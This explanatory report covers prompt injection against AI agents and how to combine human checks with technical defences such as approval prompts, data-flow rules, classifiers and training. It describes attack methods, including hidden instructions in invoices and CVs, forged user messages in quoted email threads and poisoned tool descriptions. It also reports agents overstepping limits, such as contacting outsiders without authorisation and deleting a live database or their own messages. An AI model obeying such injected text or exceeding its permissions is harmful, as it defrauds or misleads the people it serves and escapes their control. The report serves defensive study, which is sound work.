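Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. But an agent may be hijacked after the user approves the plan, when the agent opens a document it needs to read as part of that plan. Approval therefore protects the user only if separate software blocks actions outside the plan. The plan also has to be specific, since a plan to "pay outstanding invoices" would allow a payment to the attacker.

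In a blog post, Ou says the dominant approach among developers is to approve the safe majority of actions automatically and ask people about the dangerous few. Suppose software filters the 1,000 requests in the earlier example this way and forwards 50 to a person, including both malicious ones. If she refuses the same shares of malicious and legitimate requests as before, she still stops 1.3 attacks but refuses only about 3 legitimate actions instead of 70. One in 25 of the requests she sees is now malicious, compared with one in 500 before, which may keep her more alert. She also has time to check each request properly.

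This protection depends on which requests the software forwards to a person. If it forwards only one of the two malicious requests, nobody can refuse the other. A large payment is obviously risky, but reading a file looks harmless because it changes nothing, even though a password in that file can't be taken back once it has left the company. Software therefore has to treat sending data to outsiders as irreversible. Auto mode's classifier should never approve certain transfers of this kind, so a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

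The clerk should see the prompt just before the first payment to a new account. It could ask whom she spoke to when she called the phone number on file for the supplier, rather than whether she approves the payment.

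## Does training people reduce the harm?

Prompting the clerk to say whom she spoke to at the supplier presupposes that she knew she was supposed to call. Training could teach her that rule, how attackers manipulate an assistant, or what a manipulated report tends to look like.

| Training teaches | Example | What would show that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about attacks | Hidden text in an invoice can change what the assistant writes | Weeks later, she rejects more manipulated outputs but no more correct ones |
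| Cues to spot | A sender's address with one letter wrong | She also catches attacks that don't contain the exact cues from the course |
| Procedures to follow | Call the stored number before paying a new account | She makes the call even when nothing looks wrong |

In each case, the training should be tested with an attack the trainee doesn't expect. Promising to be more careful, as most of the HAT-Lab participants who noticed an attack did, isn't enough. Facts and cues help only if they lead the trainee to doubt the manipulated output, whereas a procedure can stop one that looks perfect.

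A limited search found no trial that trained people against manipulated outputs and then measured their behaviour in a later, unannounced attack. The closest experiments either tested people in the same session as the training or used ordinary errors instead of manipulated outputs.

### Telling people how AI can mislead them

The most encouraging result comes from *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). In two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked to a language model that the researchers had instructed to change their minds about a political topic, such as housing policy. Some first read a short warning that people can prompt these models to persuade, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48%. Adding to the warning which side the model would argue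 for made no clear difference.

The percentage makes the effect sound larger than it was. Without a warning, people shifted by an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the warning reduced the average shift by about 2 points. Comparing those averages gives a reduction of only about a quarter. How far people shifted varied a lot between the two experiments and across their topics, so any single figure depends on how the analysis weights them.

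Participants read the warning just before the conversation, so the experiments tested the effect of a reminder rather than what people remember from a course. Every participant also faced a model that was trying to persuade them, so the results can't show whether the warning would make people resist honest advice as well.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, suggest that this is a real danger. They gave 36 Estonian high school students eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Half of the recommendations were wrong. Before starting the puzzles, some students read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, while the others read only a general introduction.

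| | Full text | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong recommendations | 49% | 56% |
| Rejected correct recommendations | 37% | 19% |

With the full text, the average student followed 0.3 fewer wrong recommendations and 0.7 fewer correct ones over eight puzzles. Only the drop in correct ones was statistically significant, and the drop in wrong ones could easily be chance. The trade-off would be much worse at work, where attacks are rare. Still, 36 students are too few to rule out a useful reduction in overreliance, and Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which a short text did reduce it.

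In 47 of the 69 cases where the students rejected a wrong recommendation, they then chose a different wrong answer. TRR 318's *Study published*, a German research group's summary of work by Peters and Scharlau, describes a similar problem. Participants classified geometric shapes with advice from an AI that got worse during the experiment, and urging them to be sceptical tended to lower their performance.

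Even people who know that an AI is manipulating them may not know what to do about it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposes an AI's manipulative tactics as it uses them. Participants challenged the substance of the AI's advice about six times as often as they challenged its intent. Arguing over the advice gives a manipulative agent another chance to persuade, so training should also teach people when to end the conversation and seek advice elsewhere.

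### Practising what to do

Teaching people to look for cues has worked poorly so far. Studying 100 altered mammograms next to the originals hardly improved radiologists' ability to spot new altered ones. Cues also go out of date, because an attacker who knows which cues a course teaches can avoid leaving them.

Practice looks more promising. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils in a French middle school, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop explained how language models work and fail, then had pupils rehearse a routine of predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, trying it, judging the answer, and revising the prompt if necessary.

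Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a language model. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information. Pupils from the workshop used these poor prompts 52% of the time, compared with 67% for the other pupils. When they used one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other pupils. They used the good prompts almost as often as the other pupils did, so the workshop had not simply taught them to reject suggested prompts.

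The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended but missed the test, and nobody was attacking the model. But the study measured what pupils did, which matters because their answers to questionnaires about AI and their own thinking did not reliably predict how they behaved.

Training may also leave part of the problem in place. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, examined how people's own mistakes end up in the advice they get from an AI that tends to agree with them. Lessons in AI literacy and prompting reduced direct copying of users' mistakes, but mistakes still carried over into the advice. The researchers conclude that the system itself probably needs to change too.

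The flight simulator that Li and colleagues propose is also meant to give people practice, and one of their results is consistent with the idea that practice helps. HAT-Lab participants who reported, or were unsure about, an earlier bad experience with AI noticed the manipulation 9.5% of the time, compared with 5.0% for everyone else, so both groups missed more than 90% of the attacks. Bad experiences may teach people to look more closely, but people who already look closely are also more likely to have caught an AI making mistakes.

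A proper trial would be fairly simple to design. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes randomly assigning people to lessons that expose them to AI failures, lessons that only state facts, or no lessons. After a delay, researchers would measure how people actually use AI and test whether the lessons help with kinds of distortion they did not cover. The delay is essential because, in misinformation research the paper cites, the protection from such lessons began to weaken after about 13 days without a refresher.

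### Two large trials of phishing training

Researchers have run trials of training against phishing emails. This evidence is indirect, but it comes from people doing their ordinary jobs. Many companies send their staff fake phishing emails and show a lesson to anyone who clicks, a method known as embedded training.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) and *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) each compared employees who received such lessons with a randomly chosen group who did not.

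| | Lain and colleagues | Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 14,733 at a large company | 19,789 at a US hospital system |
| Duration | 15 months | 8 months |
| Fake emails per person | 8 | Up to 8 |
| Lesson after a click | A web page with tips, a video and optional quizzes | One of four web pages, static or interactive, with general advice or advice about the email |
| Clicks without training | 3,087 (about 5.2% of emails) | About 13.8% of emails |
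| Clicks with training | 3,593 (about 6.1% of emails) | About 12.0% of emails |

(The percentages are calculated from the published results. Those for the hospital average the rates for ten different emails.)

At the company, training made things slightly worse, and a survey of employees suggests why. Of those who remembered seeing the training page, 43% said it made them feel safe and 40% said it showed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the survey, but some HAT-Lab participants reacted to warnings the same way.

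At the hospital, training produced a real but small improvement of 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more. 1.8% of staff clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. An attacker can therefore gain much more by writing a better email than the hospital gained by training its staff.

Staff completed only 24% of the training sessions, and over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Staff who didn't click received no lesson, although 56% clicked at least once during the eight months, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails.

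People who completed an interactive lesson later had 19% lower odds of clicking than people who received one but didn't complete it. Those who completed it may have been more careful to begin with, but Ho and colleagues think the lesson itself probably helped, because completing a static lesson brought no such benefit.

Making training compulsory may not solve the problem. The hospital required all staff to take a security course every year, but those who had taken it recently were no less likely to click. Ho and colleagues also cite a study in which frequent clickers still clicked more than their coworkers after a mandatory intensive course.

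Older experiments had more positive results, but many took place in laboratories, where volunteers spent several minutes on the material. Researchers still disagree about how well training works. In *Beyond the Click*, Dawkins and Haney asked three experts why so many programmes fail to change behaviour.

Lessons may work mainly as reminders. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a follow-up to the company trial, trained staff did slightly better than untrained staff but, according to Ho and colleagues' summary, no better than staff who received only an email about the consequences of failing again. This fits the political experiments, where people read the warning just before they needed it.

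The company trial also put warnings on some of the simulated phishing emails. Staff clicked 3,964 times without a warning and 1,427 times with a short one, a drop of 64%. The warnings were always right because they appeared only on simulated phishing emails, whereas a real detector would make mistakes. Even so, reminding staff as they decided whether to click helped far more than giving them a lesson after an earlier mistake.

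### Would training against manipulated outputs work better?

A manipulated output comes from a tool that the person chose and that is usually right, whereas a phishing email comes unsolicited from a stranger. Li and colleagues argue that people who delegate work to an agent think of it as a collaborator, so telling them to "be careful" achieves little. A ranking of job candidates also has nothing like a sender's address to check. On this view, training against manipulated outputs should work even less well than phishing training.

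With both phishing and manipulated AI outputs, people are trying to finish another task, attacks are rare, and the attacker can keep improving the bait. These shared conditions are plausible reasons for the weak results of phishing training.

Training people to follow procedures seems most promising, because procedures don't require them to detect anything. A rule to confirm new bank details by phone works the same way whether the false details came from a phishing email or a hijacked assistant. Suppose a clerk calls about half the time, and a call always exposes the fraud. An attempt to steal $18,000 then costs the company about $9,000 on average. If training gets her to call nine times out of ten, the average loss falls to $1,800.

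Procedures are also easier to measure than vigilance. The company can check whether the clerk calls by comparing its phone records with the 20 genuine changes of bank details each year, without waiting for an attack or staging one.

Those 20 calls are also the procedure's weakness, because she may come to see them as a waste of time if each one confirms that the supplier is honest. The rule covers only actions that someone thought of in advance, and no standard phone call would confirm a summary of 300 emails. None of these trials tested confirming payments by phone, so the case for it here rests on reasoning.

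### Users as sensors

Training usually aims to stop each person from making a mistake, but it can also aim to get the few people who notice an attack to tell everyone else. *Utilising the concept of human-as-a-security-sensor* (Heartfield, 2017) develops this idea for attacks that deceive people, and *An eye for deception* (Heartfield, Loukas and Gan) argues that people can be better than technical measures at detecting them.

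That advantage may be smaller with manipulated outputs. When hidden text on a CV changes a model's assessment, the manager sees only the assessment. But if one manager notices a problem and reports it, that can be enough for the company to find the document responsible and check every other output that relied on it.

Lain and colleagues added a button for reporting suspicious emails to the company's email program. About 29% of the participants used it at least once, and they kept using it throughout the 15 months. Around 10% of the reports on the fake emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The researchers estimate that if a phishing email reached 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, and the first report would very probably arrive within five minutes.

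Only 68% of the reports were accurate, or 79% if reporting spam counts as correct. The errors caused little extra work, because software sorted the reports first. Of 7,191 real emails that employees reported, the security staff had to judge 689, about one and a half a day. During the last five months, the reports led to the discovery of 252 real phishing campaigns with almost 29,000 emails.

Employees who were told that they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more than those who were not. The comparison is not entirely fair, because everyone who got this feedback had already caught at least one phishing email, while some people in the other group had not. Still, feedback takes little effort to give, and people who never hear what happened to their reports have little reason to send another.

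Some people also reported an email right after falling for it, including 6% of those who took the bait and received no training page. In the harm formula, these reports lower the chance that nobody reverses the act, since the company can then reset a password or stop a payment. Employees will only admit such mistakes if they don't expect punishment.

A report button for an AI assistant would have to save the conversation, the documents the assistant read and the tools it used along with the output, because the same request may produce a different answer a minute later. The security team could then run the request again without the suspicious document and see whether the answer changes.

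Without a reporting button, a person who notices something odd may fix only their own copy, as one participant in Ryu and colleagues' experiment did. In a workplace, this would have left colleagues with the same tampered tool exposed. Reporting would help less against an attack aimed at a single manager.

### What the EU requires

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act covers AI literacy, roughly the knowledge people need to use AI competently. It applies to providers, which develop AI systems or have them developed, and to deployers, which use them in their work. Under an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, both must still take measures to support AI literacy among their employees and others acting on their behalf, but they don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level, according to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026). The law firm Abreu Advogados interprets the change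 the same way in its guide, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the European Commission wanted to replace the duty with a task for itself and the member states, who would only have encouraged companies to comply. The European Parliament rejected this in March 2026 and proposed the wording about support, which the final law follows closely.

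A company could probably meet a duty to support literacy with a course that works no better than the hospital's annual training, because the duty doesn't require it to show that anyone behaves differently. To reduce harm as well, the company would have to measure what its staff do, such as how often they confirm new bank details or report a planted fake.

The duty also covers staff who build and configure AI systems, whose decisions affect every user. Technical expertise alone doesn't guarantee safe habits, as the security specialists with poisoned coding tools showed. A useful procedure for an engineer setting up the invoice assistant would be to test it before launch with an invoice that contains hidden instructions.

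## How should human checks and technical defences be combined?

An engineer who tests the invoice assistant with hidden instructions may find that it follows some of them. She can then restrict what the assistant can do, or ask a person to check its work. Most companies will need both, but researchers disagree about which they should rely on more.

### Only the user knows what she wanted

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that people must be involved because an agent's action is safe only if it fits what the user wanted, which only the user knows. For instance, whether an agent should delete every temporary file in a project depends on how the user works.

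Even a better model cannot recover the information that a request such as "fix this bug" leaves out. In one cited experiment, letting agents ask the user questions improved task success by up to 74%.

Wang and colleagues also object to having one language model guard another, since text that fools the first may fool the second. Ordinary software can enforce a rule that an agent may read only the files in one folder, without having to judge any text. Their argument is good, but it supports having a person set limits in advance at least as much as having a person approve each action.

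The researchers also surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026, along with 59 research papers.

| Measure | Products | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the files, tools or networks an agent can use | 16 | 4 |
| Approval of actions as the agent works | 15 | 5 |
| Written policies | 14 | 13 |
| Labels marking which data to trust | 0 | 8 |
| Automatic checks of actions against the user's request | 0 | 5 |

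Wang and colleagues treat the products as a natural experiment in which companies independently settled on measures that involve people. But their survey recorded only which features each product has, so it doesn't show whether those features stop attacks. Companies could have other reasons to use approval prompts, which are easy to add and move responsibility to the user. Some products with approval prompts, such as GitHub's Copilot CLI, also have a mode that skips them.

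The figure for written policies appears too high. The detailed table has 14 entries but covers only 11 products, because three entries are parts of Claude Code and two are parts of Cursor. The policies also vary in strength. Five of the 14 rely on the agent's own language model to obey them, which the researchers liken to asking the agent to promise to behave.

By design, the survey covered measures that involve people and excluded fully automated ones, so it is weak evidence that companies avoid automation.

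### Does any product trust a model alone?

In their survey, Wang and colleagues write that no deployed system trusts a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe. Newer products such as Claude Code's auto mode make this claim harder to maintain. Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced a month before the survey's cut-off, checks risky actions against what the user asked for. This is very similar to the approach in the last row of the table, for which Wang and colleagues counted no products.

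OpenAI released its automatic reviewer for Codex in late April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions by agents inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, an isolated area that limits the damage an agent can do, and needed no review. The other 720 would previously have interrupted a person. The reviewer approved 713 and rejected 7. After four of those rejections the agent found a safer way to continue, so a person had to step in only three times.

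A narrower version of the claim still holds, because fixed rules still apply. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the agent keeps the same sandbox and the same file and network limits, and only the reviewer changes. In Anthropic's Claude Code, rules that forbid an action apply in every mode, even the one that skips approval. But people don't approve most of these actions individually, so current practice is no longer evidence that agents need a person to approve each one.

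People using these products still have to say what they want, and no model can take over that job. Both reviewers depend on it because they judge each action against the user's request. This is the part of Wang and colleagues' case that holds up best, but it doesn't show that people must also approve each step.

### Rules that don't depend on attention

The opposing view is that safety should not depend on people paying attention. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands the longer they worked, while an attacker can keep trying. Frequent requests for approval also lead people to weaken their own protection. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed Codex to run any command beginning with "python", which lets it do almost anything a program can do.

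A system-level defence uses ordinary software outside the model to decide which actions to allow. One kind, information-flow control, attaches labels to data and tracks them as the agent works. One set of labels marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything the agent derives from a mixture of the two counts as untrusted. A second set records who may read the data.

Suppose the invoice assistant may release a payment only if it based that decision entirely on trusted data. Once it reads an outside invoice, everything it proposes is labelled untrusted, and the software blocks the payment or asks a person. The software checks the label and never interprets the text, so hidden text has no effect on the check, however persuasive it is. Another rule can stop data from leaving the company unless every recipient already has permission to read it.

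Applying the rules this strictly would make the assistant almost useless, since its job is to read invoices. A system called FIDES therefore keeps outside text in sealed containers. The model that plans the work can pass a container from one tool to another without reading the contents, and a second, isolated model can extract a detail such as a date. If the planning model needs to read the text itself, it can open the container, but its later actions are then more restricted.

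Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, measured how much human attention such rules save. Earlier tests made the rules look expensive, because agents that had to obey them completed fewer tasks. The researchers, from Microsoft, EPFL and TU Wien, object that this comparison gave the other agents unlimited freedom to act, although real products would require a person to approve their consequential actions, such as sending an email. They propose two measures:

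*approvals needed = number of actions that the rules don't allow automatically, added up over all completed tasks*

*completion rate at k = tasks completed with at most k approvals each ÷ all tasks*

With k = 0, the second measure gives the share of tasks that an agent completes without any approval while obeying every rule.

They also built an agent, Prudentia, on top of FIDES. They gave it the rules in advance so that it could plan around them, and instructed it to justify opening a sealed container before doing so. They compared it with three other agents on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. To count approvals, they ran the tasks without attacks and assumed that a person would approve whatever a completed task required.

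| Agent | Approvals needed (GPT-5) | Tasks completed with none (GPT-5) | Approvals needed (GPT-4o) | Tasks completed with none (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 52.0 | 35% | 59.4 | 28% |
| Same agent with data-flow rules | 40.4 | 43% | 39.4 | 38% |
| FIDES | 41.3 | 57% | 7.8 | 50% |
| Prudentia | 7.3 | 73% | 23.8 | 43% |

With GPT-5, Prudentia needed about a seventh as many approvals as the agent that always asks. It also completed more tasks when approvals were unlimited, 80% compared with 72%. Kolluri and colleagues conclude that it consistently needs fewer approvals than the alternatives, but with GPT-4o, an older model, it needed three times as many as FIDES. It completed slightly more tasks than FIDES, which added to the count, but not enough to explain the difference. Planning around the rules may only help if the model plans well.

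In a second test, with 84 attacks on agents that use a web browser, attackers diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. However, the tasks suited Prudentia because each one was to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read the text in which the attacks were hidden.

### What the rules leave to people

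Kolluri and colleagues report that no attack can succeed in the AgentDojo setting, but this assumes that a person stops every dangerous action the software refers to them. Anthropic's testers stopped about one in seven. Kolluri and colleagues measured how often an agent has to ask for approval but didn't test how well people respond. People may respond better when the agent asks less often, since someone who gets seven requests instead of fifty can give each more thought.

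Prudentia also reduces the number of approvals by letting the user endorse a whole document. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse it once instead of approving ten actions. But if the email is malicious, that one mistake lets the attacker's instructions lead to ten actions without another prompt. The researchers left out a similar shortcut for releasing private data because the right decision depends heavily on the situation. The same concern applies to endorsing an email from a stranger.

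The rules also do more to prevent harmful actions by the agent than to keep the user from being misled. In a sample task, the user asks Prudentia for a link to reset her password. Prudentia finds one in an email, which it treats as untrusted, and shows her the link without approval because displaying text is not a consequential action. A forged link could reach her in the same way. The rules would stop a hijacked agent from changing her password, but not stop her from typing it into the attacker's website.

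The defence also assumes that the agent's tools can be trusted, so it would not cover HAT-Lab's ride price attack, which hid its instructions in a tool's description.

### Why detecting attacks isn't enough

Many companies use classifiers to flag text that contains hidden instructions. This works best when an attack looks different from ordinary text. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested attacks that resemble ordinary text.

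They wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in only one clause. One version claimed authority, for example by stating that company policy had already authorised the user's assistant to send confirmations. The other might say only that an automated reply would be fine. Neither contained giveaway phrases such as "ignore all instructions". They then tested whether two classifiers from Meta could tell the versions apart without being given the user's request to her assistant.

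The classifiers had AUROC scores of 0.43 and 0.59. AUROC is the chance that a classifier rates a randomly chosen email that claims authority as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. A perfect classifier scores 1 and a coin flip scores 0.5, so the better classifier did only slightly better than guessing.

The classifiers are not entirely to blame, since they are designed to detect a different kind of text and an email's claim of authority may be true. The larger problem is that whether the assistant should reply depends on the user's request, which is not in the email. If she asked only for a summary, the assistant should not reply to either version, but if she asked it to confirm receipt, it should reply to both.

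Training a model to resist attacks did not solve this. When the user wanted only a summary, Meta's Llama 3.3 replied to about half the emails. SecAlign, a version trained to resist prompt injection, replied to more than 85%. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest its training may have taught it to avoid the wording of typical attacks, which these emails did not use.

An attacker who can revise his emails does much better still. The researchers had one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 write emails to trick an assistant running on another copy. It made three separate series of attempts in each of 150 scenarios, with up to 15 emails per series. The attack succeeded in 96.7% of cases, compared with under 1% for the original emails. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user inside the quoted thread, which the assistant treated as a real instruction from her.

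Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can block every such attack without also blocking legitimate requests. Suppose an email says the department head has approved a refund. Whether she approved it or an attacker made it up, the assistant receives exactly the same information. If it pays with probability *p*, it carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the genuine refund with probability 1 − *p*. These two error probabilities add up to 1, so making the assistant more cautious reduces one only by increasing the other.

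The paper's title goes further than its proof, which does not show that such indistinguishable cases will always exist. A phone call to the department head or a record of approvals that outsiders can't edit would distinguish these two cases. Data-flow rules that isolate the email would keep a false approval from causing a payment, but they would also delay a true one until somebody confirmed it.

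People can also help by saying beforehand what an agent must not do. In another experiment, which involved no attacker, 100 email threads each contained one request that the user had authorised and one that she had not, such as confirming a deal with an outside supplier. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of the threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that messages to outsiders needed her approval, GPT-5.2's share fell to 12% and the other two models' shares fell to zero. Adding that one sentence took far less effort than supervising each action, although ordinary users may not think to do it.

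### When both checks miss the same attack

Suppose 100 attacks reach a company, a filter stops 90, and people notice 10% of the rest, so nine get through. This assumes that attacks that evade the filter are as easy to notice as any others. If they evade it because they look normal, they will probably look normal to people too, and nearly all ten will get through.

The general formula is:

*chance of getting through = chance that the filter misses × chance that the person misses, given that the filter has missed*

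The average number of attacks people notice is not enough to work this out. Suppose a clerk would notice ten of the 100 attacks if she saw them all.

| Which ten she would notice | Caught after the filter | Get through |
|---|---|---|
| A random ten | about 1 | about 9 |
| Ten that the filter also stops | 0 | 10 |
| The ten that the filter misses | 10 | 0 |

She is equally observant in every row, but her contribution ranges from worthless to decisive.

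Anthropic's test with dangerous commands shows some of this overlap. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, when at their overall rate they would have refused about 16. The gap is probably too large to be chance, and one likely reason is that the missed commands looked less dangerous.

A second check is therefore most useful when it relies on independent evidence, as the clerk's call to the supplier does. This also applies to automated checks. Besides the classifier that judges Claude Code's actions, Anthropic uses a separate detector to scan the files and web pages that the agent reads, which the classifier doesn't receive. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, the classifier still missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

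A company can measure the overlap in its defences by testing its filter and its staff on the same planted attacks and comparing which ones each missed. Separate scores for the filter and the staff would not show how many attacks both missed.

### Limiting an act or undoing it

Since some attacks will get past both checks, the damage depends on what the agent can do and whether anyone can reverse its actions.

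| Act | Limit | Way to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a project's files | Access to one folder | Restore an earlier version |
| Deleting email | No permanent deletion | Keep deleted messages for 30 days |
| Paying a supplier | Only accounts already on record, up to a set amount | Hold the payment for two days |
| Sending confidential data | Only approved recipients | None |

Undoing an action afterwards interferes less with ordinary work. Claude Code edits files inside a project without a check by the classifier, partly because version control, which keeps earlier versions, lets people review the changes later. But somebody has to notice the problem in time. If a company holds the fraudulent $18,000 payment for two days, and there is a 30% chance that someone discovers the fraud in that time, the expected loss falls only to $12,600.

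A limit on what the assistant can do works whether or not anyone notices the manipulation. If the assistant can't pay accounts that aren't on record, the hidden text in the invoice can't make it pay one. But someone has to predict which actions are dangerous, and every limit also blocks some legitimate work.

Limits also tend to loosen over time. Wang and colleagues found that permissions in most products only grow, as each click on "always allow" adds to what an agent can do. No product they examined showed users how far the agent's permissions had expanded during a session. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database, which they trace to settings that let it change live data during a development task. Nobody had attacked the agent, but an attacker who hijacked one with those settings could have done the same. Making extra permissions expire when a task ends would be a sensible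 default.

The agent should also have no access to whatever the company needs for recovery. HAT-Lab's email agent deleted the attacker's message and its own reply. Backups would not have helped if the agent could have deleted them too.

### Dividing the work

The company with the invoice assistant handles 1,000 invoices a year, and 979 of them are payable to an account already on record. Software can check these against the stored account number and the original order, then pay them without prompting anyone. If an attacker inflates one of these invoices, the comparison with the order should expose it, and even if it didn't, the money would go to a supplier the company knows.

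The other 21 invoices contain new bank details. For these, the assistant should be able to prepare a payment but not release it until the clerk has called the supplier, because neither the filter nor the data-flow rules can verify whether the supplier changed banks.

Before the first invoice arrives, the company's managers also have to decide what the assistant is for and which acts it must never perform, such as changing a supplier's phone number. Where possible, they should enforce those decisions with software rather than through the assistant's instructions, because a hijacked model may ignore instructions.

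After a failure, staff need a way to report it, and the security team needs records that the assistant can't alter. Technical defences can make attacks less likely to be reported. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked two models to summarise emails containing attacks and flag anything suspicious. Neither model carried out the attacks, but Llama 3.3 flagged 89.8% of them, while SecAlign, the version trained to resist them, flagged only 54.6%. If an attack fails and nobody is told, the company is unprepared when the attacker tries it on another system. Tests of a defence should therefore count the attacks it reports as well as those it stops.

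A hiring assistant needs a different division of work between software and people, because its ranking is advice and there may be no harmful action to block. Software can remove hidden text before the model reads the CV, but the manager has to judge what remains. She can also read a few CVs from lower down the list, in case a better candidate was ranked there.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act treats many recruitment systems as high-risk and sets requirements for both human oversight and technical defences. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning and adversarial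 examples (inputs designed to make a model err). It does not mention prompt injection, but hidden text in a CV plausibly counts as such an input.

Neither duty applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the July 2026 amendment moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

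A high-risk system has to satisfy both articles, so a provider can't substitute a human reviewer for cybersecurity or a good filter for oversight. But Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors the reviewer must catch. An AI hiring assistant could have a clearly marked override button that managers almost never press, and the employer would need to plant test CVs to find out whether they press it when they should.
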